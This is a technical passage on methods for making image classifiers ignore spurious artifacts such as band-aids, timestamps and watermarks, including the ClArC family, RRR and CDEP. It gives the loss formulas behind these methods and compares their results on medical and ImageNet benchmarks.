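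Other methods replace the yes-or-no decision with a graded one. According to *GAPS* (2026), dynamically scaled steering adjusts its strength to the output of a trained detector, and GAPS also turns steering on or off for each neuron. A graded version of R-ClArC could partly correct an image when the detector's output is uncertain, instead of leaving it unchanged. It would also partly alter clean images that resemble the artifact, so it would reduce the effect of the detector's mistakes but not eliminate it.

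### When the condition is right

A perfect detector would protect clean images, but it would not improve the projection. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that R-ClArC can still alter valid concepts in images with an artifact. For example, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on ISIC 2019 images with natural artifacts fell from 83.9% to 58.9% with the combined condition, and P-ClArC caused almost the same drop. Some loss is expected when a network can no longer use a helpful shortcut.

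They also concede that suppressing a single direction may not be enough. In ResNet-18, the signal-CAV for band-aids had an average cosine of only 0.41 with the activation change caused by pasting a band-aid onto individual images. At that angle, the projection leaves 91% of the change's length. CAVs from ordinary dataset images aligned even less, with a cosine of 0.17 in ResNet-18 and −0.08 in EfficientNet-B0.

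Pahde and colleagues later compared the plain and reactive projections on other medical artifacts. For the black microscope circle in VGG-16, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. When every test image had the circle, P-ClArC raised accuracy from 25% to 58%, and the reactive version raised it to 59%. Applying the projection only when the circle was present therefore avoided nearly all the harm to clean images, but accuracy was still much lower on images with the circle. In a vision transformer, neither version reduced clean accuracy, but both raised accuracy on images with the circle only slightly, from 27% to 30%.

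## Fine-tuning the model to ignore the artifact

Unlike the projections, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC continue training the network, so it can learn to rely more on other features. A-ClArC changes the training data, and RR-ClArC changes the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In most of the original experiments, fine-tuning lasted ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

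### Adding the artifact to every class

A band-aid helps predict the diagnosis only because it appears beside moles and not beside other lesions. Removing the band-aids or adding them to images of every class would break this link. Anders and colleagues prefer adding them because it is usually easier. For example, an opaque watermark is easy to paste onto another image, but removing it can't recover the pixels it covered.

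The first step is to build an *artifact model* $h$, a function that turns a clean sample into one with the artifact. The team fits it so that the altered clean samples come as close as possible, on average, to real samples with the artifact. If $h$ can only add a fixed vector, the best choice is the difference between the two group means, which points in the same direction as the signal-CAV. For images, the team uses a blend:

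$$h(x) = (1-\alpha)\circ x + \alpha \circ z.$$

Here $z$ contains the artifact's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is its opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1. Outside the watermark, $\alpha$ is zero and the image stays the same. The team extracted the watermarks by hand.

Artifacts that are hard to paste into an image, such as mannequin heads, have to be added at an inner layer. The artifact model then uses the P-ClArC formula with $z$ set to the average of the affected samples, so it moves every sample to that average's position along the CAV.

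Fine-tuning then works as follows.

1. Freeze the chosen layer and all layers before it, so that $h$ stays valid.
2. Apply $h$ to each training sample with a fixed probability, whatever its class, and keep the correct label.
3. Train the remaining layers on the result. If $h$ works on pixels, these are all the layers of the network.

Ideally, the artifact would then be equally common in every class. Random insertion doesn't quite achieve this, because one class already had the artifact. Suppose 20% of its images show a watermark and the analyst adds the watermark to half of all images. It then appears in 60% of that class and 50% of each other class. The watermark is still evidence for the class, but much weaker evidence than when no other class had it. Adding it only to images that lack it, with a lower probability in the affected class, would remove the difference.

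### Why the decision boundary turns back

Anders and colleagues illustrate the effect with logistic regression on two classes that differ along one axis. Without an artifact, training places the boundary perpendicular to this axis. They then shift some samples of one class along the other axis, as an artifact would. The boundary rotates, although it still separates all the training samples. When they add the same shift to some samples of the other class and continue training, the boundary rotates back almost to its original position.

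The gradient of the loss explains this. Let $x_1$ be the useful feature, $x_2$ the artifact, $y$ the label (1 or 0) and $p$ the probability that the model assigns to the positive class. One sample contributes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = (p - y)\,x_2$$

to the gradient for the artifact's weight $w_2$. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction. Samples without the artifact have $x_2 = 0$ and contribute nothing. As long as only positive samples have the artifact, $p - y$ is negative for all of them, so they can only increase $w_2$.

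The earlier logistic regression example had weights $(1, 2)$, a bias of 0 and an artifact that raised $x_2$ by 3. The table shows what happens when a positive and a negative sample both have the artifact.

| Sample | $p$ at $w_2 = 2$ | Contribution | $p$ at $w_2 = 0$ | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive, $(1, 3)$ | 0.999 | −0.003 | 0.73 | −0.81 |
| Negative, $(-1, 3)$ | 0.993 | 2.98 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

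At $w_2 = 2$, the model gives the negative sample a probability close to 1 of being positive. This large error outweighs the tiny error on the positive sample, so training reduces $w_2$. At $w_2 = 0$, the two samples' contributions to the gradient cancel.

The result holds for other numbers too, as long as the artifact is independent of both the class and the useful feature. The average of $(p - y)\,x_2$ at $w_2 = 0$ is then the average of $p - y$ times the average of $x_2$. Fitting the bias makes the average of $p - y$ zero, so a weight of zero is optimal. Training also adjusts $w_1$ and the bias, so unlike a projection, it can correct a threshold that was set for samples with the artifact.

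### What the original tests found

Fine-tuning worked best on coloured MNIST. The team continued training the networks they had trained with one coloured digit, this time with 20% of the images of every digit in the same colour. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on realistic ones, even those that had scored only about 10% before. The problem barely showed on realistic test data, where the uncorrected networks were only about 0.02% more accurate than on clean data.

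This was an easy case, because the team knew which colour to add and tested with the same one. For ImageNet, they had to use the artifacts that SpRAy had suggested. For each artifact, they fine-tuned a VGG-16 on 100 of the 1,000 classes, adding the artifact to 20% or 50% of the training images. As a control, they fine-tuned the same network in the same way on unaltered images. They compared the two networks on the ordinary validation images and on a copy of those images with the artifact added to every one.

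| Artifact | Effect of A-ClArC on accuracy with the artifact in every image |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters in "carton" | Clear improvement over the control |
| Cutting pattern in "jigsaw puzzle" | The control collapsed, while the corrected network reached about 50% |
| Mannequin head in "stole" | Slight improvement |
| Watermark in "garbage truck" | Very slight improvement at best |
| Alibaba watermark in "carton" | No visible improvement |
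| Rounded corners in "stole" | Neither network was much affected by the artifact |

In the last three cases, there was little to correct, since even the control lost little accuracy when every image had the artifact. Anders and colleagues suggest that the Alibaba watermark has little effect because it is small, occurs in several classes and sits in a corner that random cropping may often have removed during training. They found the result for "garbage truck" surprising. Their relevance maps showed that A-ClArC reduced the relevance of the watermark in that class, so the network may have used the watermark without depending on it.

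Average accuracy on the ordinary images did not visibly fall for any artifact, but this average could hide a large drop in the affected class. With 100 classes of equal size, a network that failed on every jigsaw puzzle would lose only one percentage point of average accuracy. In many jigsaw puzzle images, the cutting pattern is the only feature that identifies the class, so a network that ignored it completely would probably fail on those.

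The team's comparison of layers, described earlier, used the same CAV for both the fine-tuning and the test, instead of pasting the artifact into images. The corrected networks were far more accurate than the controls for all four artifacts, and at the best layer they did almost as well as on ordinary images. But the procedure mixes the original activations and the CAV half and half, so part of the advantage may come from training on weakened activations.

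This test can be misleading, as it was for the class "ocarina", a small wind instrument, whose artifact was a coloured pattern. A-ClArC greatly improved accuracy when the team added the CAV, and the network had learned to ignore that direction, but the relevance maps showed that it still used the full pattern. Anders and colleagues conclude that the CAV probably did not capture the artifact well enough, either because the pattern varies too much between images or because the example images were unsuitable.

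The relevance maps for the other three artifacts were more encouraging. In a jigsaw puzzle of a panda, the corrected network relied less on the visible puzzle pieces and more on the panda's head. For "mountain bike", the relevance moved from the grey border to the bike and its rider. The relevance changed in the same places throughout fine-tuning, while in the control the places varied. For "stole", both the corrected network and the control relied less on the mannequin's head, but the control's change was less precise and it lost more of the relevance on the stole itself.

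### Penalising explanations of the input

Dreyer and colleagues argue that A-ClArC may remove a shortcut only partially because it regulates the network indirectly. The gradient above suggests one reason, since an added artifact affects the weights only through the error $p - y$. If a network already classifies most of its training images correctly and with high confidence, adding the artifact may cause few errors, and training then does little to reduce the network's remaining sensitivity to it.

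A more direct approach is to add the network's use of the artifact to the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this for the input. Their method, known as RRR, requires a mask $A$ that marks the irrelevant pixels of each image $n$ with 1 and the others with 0. Besides a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

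where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The second term grows when a small change to a masked pixel would change the output. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

The masks are laborious to produce, but RRR may not need many. In a toy task with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to the other with masks for only 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, as long as every training batch included some of those images. They chose a penalty instead of deleting the masked pixels because people draw masks imprecisely.

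RRR works best for artifacts in a clear location. A change in brightness affects the whole image, so the mask would have to cover everything, including the bones or the lesion. The loss then penalises sensitivity to any pixel, whether or not it relates to the artifact. When Dreyer and colleagues tested RRR on brightened hand radiographs, VGG-16's accuracy did not change. Their heatmaps for such artifacts showed attention moving to arbitrary features.

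Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced, measures the contribution of a whole group of pixels instead of the effect of small changes. As the image passes through the network, CDEP splits every layer's output into two parts, $\beta$ for the chosen group $S$ and $\gamma$ for everything else. At the end, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the output scores. The loss penalises the distance between $\beta$ and a target value:

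$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i,S} \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \rVert_1,$$

where $i$ numbers the images. To make the network ignore a band-aid, the analyst puts the band-aid's pixels into $S$ and sets the target $t$ to zero. In this case, CDEP needs a mask just as RRR does.

Rieger and colleagues produced such masks automatically for the coloured patches in the ISIC archive by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed substantially from "typical caucasian skin tone". This saves a lot of work, but the rule could miss patches close to skin colour and wrongly select darker skin. They report anecdotally that CDEP reduced a patch's relevance more when its colour was far from this skin tone.

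CDEP can also use groups other than the artifact's pixels. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test set. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still far from a repaired network, while RRR left it at 0.2%. On a version of MNIST with a grey patch in one corner, where a mask is easy to draw, RRR reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%.

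The evidence on skin lesions is weaker. Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP raised a VGG-16's F1 score on images without patches from 0.56 to 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 they got by deleting all training images with patches. RRR lowered it to 0.46, but memory limits had forced them to use small batches and test few settings. Their test set had no malignant lesions with patches, so it could not show whether a patch would still cause the model to miss a melanoma. An independent comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), found that neither method changed accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points on either of two test sets for ISIC 2019.

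Anders and colleagues raise a more basic objection to RRR and CDEP. Explanations can be manipulated without changing the model's predictions, so a penalty on explanations might improve them without removing the shortcut. Members of the same group later used such a penalty in RR-ClArC, so the objection applies to that method too.

### Penalising sensitivity along the artifact direction

RR-ClArC takes the idea of RRR from the pixels to an inner layer and replaces the mask with the artifact direction $h$, usually a signal-CAV, which corrected the networks better than other CAVs. During fine-tuning, Dreyer and colleagues minimise

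$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2.$$

The dot product is the slope of the output along the artifact direction, and TCAV uses the same slope. Squaring it penalises positive and negative slopes alike. The analyst only has to label which images contain the artifact, and the method also works for brightness and other artifacts that have no specific location in the image. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the CAV's layer stay frozen.

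Suppose the rest of the network is linear, $\tilde f(a) = w \cdot a + b$. Its gradient is then $w$ for every input, and the penalty is $(w \cdot h)^2$. If this is zero, then

$$\tilde f(a + ch) = w \cdot a + c\,(w \cdot h) + b = \tilde f(a)$$

for any number $c$. Movement along $h$ can't affect the output, however large it is. P-ClArC gives the same guarantee by replacing $w$ with the closest vector at right angles to $h$. Fine-tuning with a very strong penalty can choose any vector at right angles to $h$, so it can find the one that fits the training data best.

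Most network heads are not linear. VGG-16, for instance, has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer. In such a head, the slope differs from place to place, and the penalty only measures it at the activations of the training samples. Let $s$ be the position along $h$, with clean samples at 0 and samples with the artifact at 3. Two neurons could compute

$$\tilde f(s) = \max(0, s-1) - \max(0, s-2).$$

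This function is flat at 0 and at 3, so the penalty is zero for every sample. But it rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so the full artifact still changes the output, even though the network is insensitive to small amounts of it.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) examines this weakness for gradient penalties on the input. In one of its examples, the decision boundary has almost no slope in the irrelevant direction at any training point, but bends between those points. The paper shows for a simplified class of models that such a penalty protects against larger changes only if the model is very smooth, and that this smoothness can reduce accuracy. It recommends training that limits how much the output changes when the irrelevant features vary. A-ClArC is closer to this approach because it moves samples the full distance the artifact would. In the earlier example,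 a clean sample moved to $s = 3$ would get a different output, and any resulting mistake would increase the loss.

A network with several classes has a slope for each output score. Dreyer and colleagues therefore take the gradient of $m \cdot \tilde f$, where $m$ contains one number per class. Setting these numbers all to 1 can hide a shortcut. If the artifact raises one score with a slope of 2 and lowers another with a slope of −2, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. They instead choose each number to be 1 or −1 at random for every sample. The penalty in this example is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half, so its average is 8, the sum of the two squared slopes. In their tests on VGG-16, this worked slightly better than using ones.

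They also compared output scores with the log-probabilities that RRR uses. Penalising the log-probabilities gave much higher accuracy on clean images for brightness in the hand radiographs, but failed to remove the timestamp shortcut in ImageNet. The output scores gave more stable results. Replacing the square with the absolute value or the cosine similarity made no significant difference.

### How strong the penalty should be

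The strength $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between a low classification error and a low slope. If $\lambda$ is too small, the shortcut remains. As $\lambda$ increases, accuracy on images with the artifact rises to a peak and then falls, because the network can no longer fit the task. The artifact's relevance is lowest near this peak. With an even stronger penalty, the heatmaps for the brightness and hidden-message artifacts stopped making sense.

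Dreyer and colleagues expect a strong penalty to do harm when the CAV is badly aligned or overlaps with useful directions. In the earlier two-neuron example, the artifact lies along $(1, 0)$, but an SVM would give the direction $(1, -1)$. If the penalty on that direction worked perfectly, the head would have to give both neurons the same weight. It could not use either neuron alone, and it could respond to the artifact only by also responding to the unrelated feature.

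$\lambda$ has no good default value. For brightness in the hand radiographs, the best $\lambda$ was $10^8$ in VGG-16, $5 \times 10^9$ in ResNet-18 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ in EfficientNet-B0. Lower values generally needed more epochs, while high ones took effect within a single epoch. With very high values, accuracy kept falling as training continued. To find the turning point, the analyst needs validation images that have the artifact in more than one class, and a natural dataset may contain few or none.

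### Correcting a single class

A timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench, a freshwater fish, but the shapes of its digits can help a network recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC treat all classes alike, so they may remove this useful information too. With RR-ClArC, the analyst can set $m$ to 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class, so that the penalty reduces the effect of the timestamp direction on the "tench" score only.

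To test this, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to half of the "tench" images in ImageNet. They also added timestamps to 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled these as "tench", which made the networks more sensitive to the timestamp. ImageNet has over a million training images but at most 1,300 per class, so the relabelled images outnumbered the real "tench" images with timestamps. The shortcut was therefore partly a backdoor, and probably stronger than a natural artifact would be.

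For each network, the team selected the 20 classes whose output scores rose most when they added a timestamp to the images. These included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "web site" and "odometer". In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on clean images of these classes. RR-ClArC with the penalty on "tench" alone preserved that accuracy, as did RRR. When the team applied RR-ClArC to all classes, accuracy on the selected ones fell about as much as with A-ClArC and P-ClArC. The loss therefore came from correcting every class rather than from the type of correction.

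The other networks showed similar trends, except that P-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the selected classes. The projection adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less than the average amount, which can help the network recognise classes with related features.

Penalising one score also has a weakness, because the prediction depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a timestamp raises the "tench" score by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. A network that keeps the "tench" score constant but lowers the others by 3 would give the same probabilities. The penalty would be zero, but the shortcut would be as strong as before. There is no evidence from the experiment that the networks did this, but measuring accuracy on clean images of clocks couldn't detect it. A test would need to add timestamps to images of other classes and count how often the corrected network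 classifies them as "tench".

### Training time

A-ClArC takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, since it only changes some activations. RR-ClArC also computes a gradient from the output back to the CAV layer, and RRR computes one all the way back to the pixels. The table shows the extra time per epoch that Dreyer and colleagues measured relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over four datasets, with the range in brackets.

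| Network | RR-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 20% (2–67%) | 73% (49–99%) |
| ResNet-18 | 8% (0–29%) | 24% (6–54%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15% (1–54%) | 756% (318–1,216%) |

CDEP avoids much of this overhead because it computes its explanation while the image passes forward through the network. According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest gradient penalties on the input more than double the memory needed, whereas CDEP adds only a small constant amount. CDEP also runs much faster when the early layers are frozen.

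For RR-ClArC, searching for $\lambda$ can take far more compute than calculating the penalty, because each value requires its own fine-tuning run. Dreyer and colleagues tested 22 values between 50 and $10^{12}$.

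## Results on medical and benchmark datasets

The results of a correction vary with the network, the artifact and how much of the network is retrained, so the most useful comparisons apply several methods to the same network. Pahde and colleagues did this in their 2025 medical study, which covers both images and heart recordings and includes a vision transformer as well as older types of network.

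### The 2025 medical study

The study used four public datasets, and the team inserted one artifact into a single class of each.

| Dataset | Samples | Task | Inserted artifact | Share of the class affected |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | Eight types of skin lesion | Black microscope circle | 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | 10,662 | Disease or no disease in the digestive tract | Timestamp | 10% of disease images |
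| CheXpert (subset) | 28,878 | Enlarged heart or not | Higher brightness | 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL | 21,837 | 23 heart conditions | Static noise in the first second of one of 12 traces | 50% of recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy |

The team also found natural artifacts in the images, such as band-aids and pacemakers, but tested the corrections only on the inserted ones. They built the biased test sets by adding the artifact to samples of every class. When every test image had the circle, VGG-16 classified 88% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, compared with 4% on clean images.

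RRR and RR-ClArC fine-tuned the trained networks with their respective penalties, at a tenth of the original learning rate. P-ClArC and R-ClArC only changed activations. The uncorrected network used for comparison was also fine-tuned, but without a penalty.

A simple way to compare the methods is by the share of lost accuracy each one recovers. In ResNet50, the circle lowered accuracy from 87% to 28%, a drop of 59 points. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on biased images to 76%, recovering 48 of the 59 points, or 81%. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean and then biased test images, with the recovered share in brackets.

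| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, circle | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 (80%) | 82 / 64 (65%) | 42 / 58 (55%) | 84 / 59 (57%) |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 (97%) | 96 / 95 (93%) | 78 / 88 (70%) | 97 / 89 (73%) |
| VGG-16, brightness | 83 / 53 | – | 83 / 82 (97%) | 77 / 78 (83%) | 83 / 78 (83%) |
| ResNet50, circle | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 (39%) | 86 / 76 (81%) | 82 / 59 (53%) | 87 / 60 (54%) |
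| ResNet50, timestamp | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 (57%) | 97 / 96 (97%) | 83 / 92 (86%) | 97 / 92 (86%) |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81 / 44 | – | 82 / 79 (95%) | 72 / 76 (86%) | 81 / 76 (86%) |
| Vision transformer, circle | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 (59%) | 81 / 31 (7%) | 81 / 30 (6%) | 81 / 30 (6%) |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 (24%) | 93 / 42 (0%) | 93 / 43 (2%) | 93 / 42 (0%) |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 31 (11%) | 80 / 32 (13%) | 80 / 32 (13%) |

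In VGG-16 and ResNet50, RR-ClArC closed 65% to 97% of the gap and lowered clean accuracy by at most three points. It always outperformed both projections on biased images. Pahde and colleagues attribute P-ClArC's weaker result on the circle to the lack of retraining.

P-ClArC and R-ClArC scored within a point of each other on biased images. This makes sense if R-ClArC's condition detected the artifact in nearly all of those images, because the two methods then apply the same projection. On clean images, P-ClArC lowered these two networks' scores by between 5 and 43 points, while R-ClArC lowered them by at most one.

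In five of the six cases, P-ClArC left the network more accurate on biased images than on clean ones. The difference between the two accuracies would therefore suggest a complete repair, even though the projection had mainly lowered accuracy on clean images. To avoid this, the recovered share is calculated as the rise in accuracy on biased images divided by the original gap.

RRR was the best method for the circle in VGG-16 but the worst for the same circle in ResNet50. These results used exact masks of the inserted artifacts, which an analyst wouldn't normally have, so the team repeated the test with masks computed from CAV heatmaps. In VGG-16, accuracy on images with the circle was 70% or 73%, depending on the type of computed mask, compared with 73% for exact masks. In ResNet50, it was 44% or 43%, compared with 51%. The computed masks covered mostly the edge of the circle, so RRR apparently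 doesn't need a mask of the whole artifact.

#### The vision transformer

None of the ClArC methods recovered more than 13% of the gap in the vision transformer. RR-ClArC's penalty reduced the average sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00 for all three artifacts, from 1.47 for the circle, 0.45 for the timestamp and 0.38 for the brightness, but accuracy on biased images hardly changed. A stronger penalty would be unlikely to help, because there was almost no sensitivity left to penalise.

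The CAV itself is the most likely weak point. The three methods that use it all failed, while RRR, which uses a mask, recovered 59% of the gap for the circle and 24% for the timestamp. The artifact was detectable in the activations, since a CAV from the transformer's last layer ranked every brightened X-ray above every unaltered one in the earlier test. A network can therefore represent an artifact clearly enough for a linear classifier to find it, yet still use it in ways that a correction along one direction does not change.

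#### Heart recordings

For the heart recordings, the team used a one-dimensional version of ResNet50. The shortcut was barely visible in overall accuracy, which fell from 96% on clean recordings to 94% when every recording had the noise. But the false positive rate for left ventricular hypertrophy rose from 0% to 43%. A 43% error rate on one of 23 conditions would lower the average across all of them by just under two points, which matches the drop in overall accuracy.

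| Method | False positives, biased recordings | Relevance on the first second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 43% | 48% |
| RRR | 32% | 57% |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% |
| P-ClArC and R-ClArC | 2% | 28% |

This is the only test in the study where the projections clearly beat RR-ClArC, and they did so without loss on clean recordings. The noise is always the same constant value in the same place, so a single direction may describe it unusually well.

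### Reveal to Revise, 2023

The medical study extended a procedure from *Reveal to Revise*, which joined the detection and correction of artifacts in a loop of four steps.

1. Find suspicious behaviour with SpRAy or by inspecting individual concepts.
2. Label the affected images, compute a CAV and use it to locate the artifact in each image.
3. Correct the network with RRR, CDEP or ClArC.
4. Measure accuracy on a poisoned test set and the remaining artifact relevance, then return to the first step.

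The loop ends when the analyst finds no further weakness. To correct each network, the team fine-tuned only its last dense layers, for ten epochs. The CAVs came from linear classifiers, because the study predates the group's switch to signal-CAVs for correction.

On ISIC 2019, the team corrected one natural artifact, the band-aid, and one inserted artifact, the words "Clever Hans". They added the words at random sizes, positions and rotations to 10% of the melanoma images. To poison the test images, they pasted in automatically cropped band-aids or inserted the text. The table gives artifact relevance and then accuracy on the poisoned images, both in percent.

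| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | CDEP | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, band-aid | 45.5 / 71.5 | 14.3 / 74.4 | 23.7 / 72.3 | 41.9 / 73.0 | 42.8 / 73.1 |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 33.1 / 76.8 | 30.3 / 77.1 | 25.4 / 77.5 | 32.0 / 75.9 | 32.9 / 76.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 45.6 / 80.1 | 34.5 / 80.1 | – | 41.3 / 80.4 | 45.7 / 80.1 |
| VGG-16, text | 76.3 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 32.4 | 78.4 / 18.9 | 76.1 / 19.1 | 75.5 / 21.0 |
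| ResNet-18, text | 37.6 / 35.6 | 16.9 / 75.7 | 22.2 / 59.4 | 33.6 / 34.4 | 38.4 / 45.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, text | 63.9 / 30.2 | 24.6 / 65.9 | – | 62.5 / 29.8 | 65.6 / 79.4 |

The band-aids are of limited use for comparing the methods, because pasting them into the images lowered accuracy by only five to nine points compared with the ordinary test set, and some of this loss may have come from covering the lesions. No method raised accuracy by more than three points. In VGG-16, RRR and CDEP reduced the relevance on the band-aids much more than the two ClArC methods did.

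The inserted text did far more damage, and the results differed sharply between networks. In EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 3.5 points. The relevance on the text did not fall. The team suggests that ClArC encourages the network to develop other strategies but does not directly penalise use of the artifact. In VGG-16, A-ClArC barely improved accuracy, and even RRR reached only 32.4%. The team concludes that the text was too strong a signal for this network to learn an alternative when only its last layers could change.

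But VGG-16 recovered most of the accuracy it lost to the same kind of text in another dataset, the Bone Age hand radiographs. The team inserted the text into half of the images from the youngest age group, which lowered the network's accuracy from 80.3% on ordinary images to 13.6% on poisoned ones. A-ClArC raised accuracy on the poisoned images to 64.7%, so the limit isn't due to VGG-16 alone.

Among the natural artifacts in this study, ClArC worked best on the lead letters in the radiographs. In ResNet-18, A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with pasted letters from 66.6% to 74.4%, close to the uncorrected network's 75.9% on ordinary images. It raised accuracy by two points in VGG-16 and lowered it slightly in EfficientNet-B0. RRR improved all three networks by 0.7 to 3.5 points.

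#### Correcting several artifacts in turn

The team then repeated the loop on VGG-16 to correct for skin markings, band-aids and rulers, which all occur naturally in ISIC 2019. They used RRR throughout and kept the earlier penalties active so the network would not relearn an artifact. The table again gives artifact relevance and poisoned accuracy.

| Artifacts corrected so far | Skin markings | Band-aids | Rulers |
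|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.4 / 71.8 | 45.5 / 71.5 | 24.2 / 68.7 |
| Skin markings | 13.1 / 72.2 | 35.0 / 72.6 | 21.3 / 68.4 |
| Skin markings and band-aids | 12.8 / 72.3 | 16.8 / 74.6 | 16.8 / 68.6 |
| All three | 14.6 / 72.4 | 15.7 / 74.5 | 8.5 / 71.8 |

Each artifact's relevance fell in the round that targeted it, and accuracy on the ordinary test set dropped only from 80.1% to 79.9%. Correcting for skin markings also reduced the relevance of band-aids by ten points. The team thinks the network may represent the two artifacts with overlapping features. After the band-aid correction, the isolated cluster of band-aid images in SpRAy disappeared.

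No new shortcuts emerged, though the team warns that retraining more of the network might produce them. All the corrections used RRR, so the experiment supports the loop as a procedure but doesn't show that ClArC can remove several artifacts in sequence.

### The RR-ClArC study, 2023 and 2024

Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC in a 2023 preprint, published at the AAAI conference in 2024. They compared it with the other methods on one natural artifact and the three inserted artifacts from their alignment tests. In Bone Age, they brightened 20% of the radiographs in the middle of five age groups. In ISIC 2019, they hid the text message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images, depending on the network. For ImageNet, they used the same "tench" timestamps as in the single-class correction test. The natural artifact was the shirt collar in CelebA photographs, where collars occur mostly with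 dark hair. The networks, trained to recognise blond hair, had learned this association.

The biased test sets for the three inserted artifacts have the artifact in every image. The biased test set for CelebA consists of ordinary test photographs that show a collar.

All the ClArC methods used a signal-CAV from the last convolutional layer, and A-ClArC and RR-ClArC retrained only the layers after it. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers there, but ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 have little more than the final classification layer. Every network was fine-tuned for ten epochs, including the uncorrected one and the one corrected with P-ClArC. The table gives clean and biased accuracy in percent, with the recovered share of the original gap in brackets. A negative share means the correction lowered accuracy on biased images.

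| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 (0%) | 78.9 / 77.4 (95%) | 77.8 / 69.0 (66%) | 78.8 / 77.7 (96%) |
| VGG-16, hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 (19%) | 75.1 / 49.0 (34%) | 75.2 / 49.5 (35%) | 74.3 / 57.0 (54%) |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 (24%) | 68.3 / 62.6 (76%) | 67.7 / 60.9 (69%) | 68.5 / 62.6 (76%) |
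| VGG-16, collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 (77%) | 56.6 / 60.8 (−202%) | 93.0 / 90.4 (70%) | 93.6 / 92.6 (90%) |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 (6%) | 75.0 / 70.7 (85%) | 74.8 / 57.4 (39%) | 71.1 / 74.2 (97%) |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 (17%) | 60.8 / 59.9 (12%) | 77.1 / 65.0 (33%) | 78.5 / 71.2 (58%) |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 (45%) | 67.0 / 61.7 (64%) | 65.0 / 63.3 (75%) | 66.5 / 64.0 (80%) |
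| ResNet-18, collar | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 (43%) | 96.5 / 64.4 (16%) | 96.1 / 62.9 (12%) | 95.8 / 75.3 (44%) |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 (16%) | 65.2 / 35.1 (−27%) | 78.0 / 54.2 (29%) | 77.6 / 70.3 (77%) |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 (27%) | 19.7 / 29.6 (−156%) | 77.7 / 72.8 (46%) | 78.7 / 75.6 (60%) |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 (29%) | 74.1 / 54.6 (7%) | 71.4 / 69.9 (81%) | 73.9 / 70.8 (85%) |
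| EfficientNet-B0, collar | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 (45%) | 96.8 / 55.0 (−9%) | 96.7 / 60.6 (6%) | 92.0 / 77.6 (50%) |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in all twelve cases, tying with P-ClArC in one. On average it recovered 72% of the gap, compared with 47% for A-ClArC and 29% for RRR. An average for P-ClArC would mean little, because the few cases where its accuracy collapsed would dominate it.

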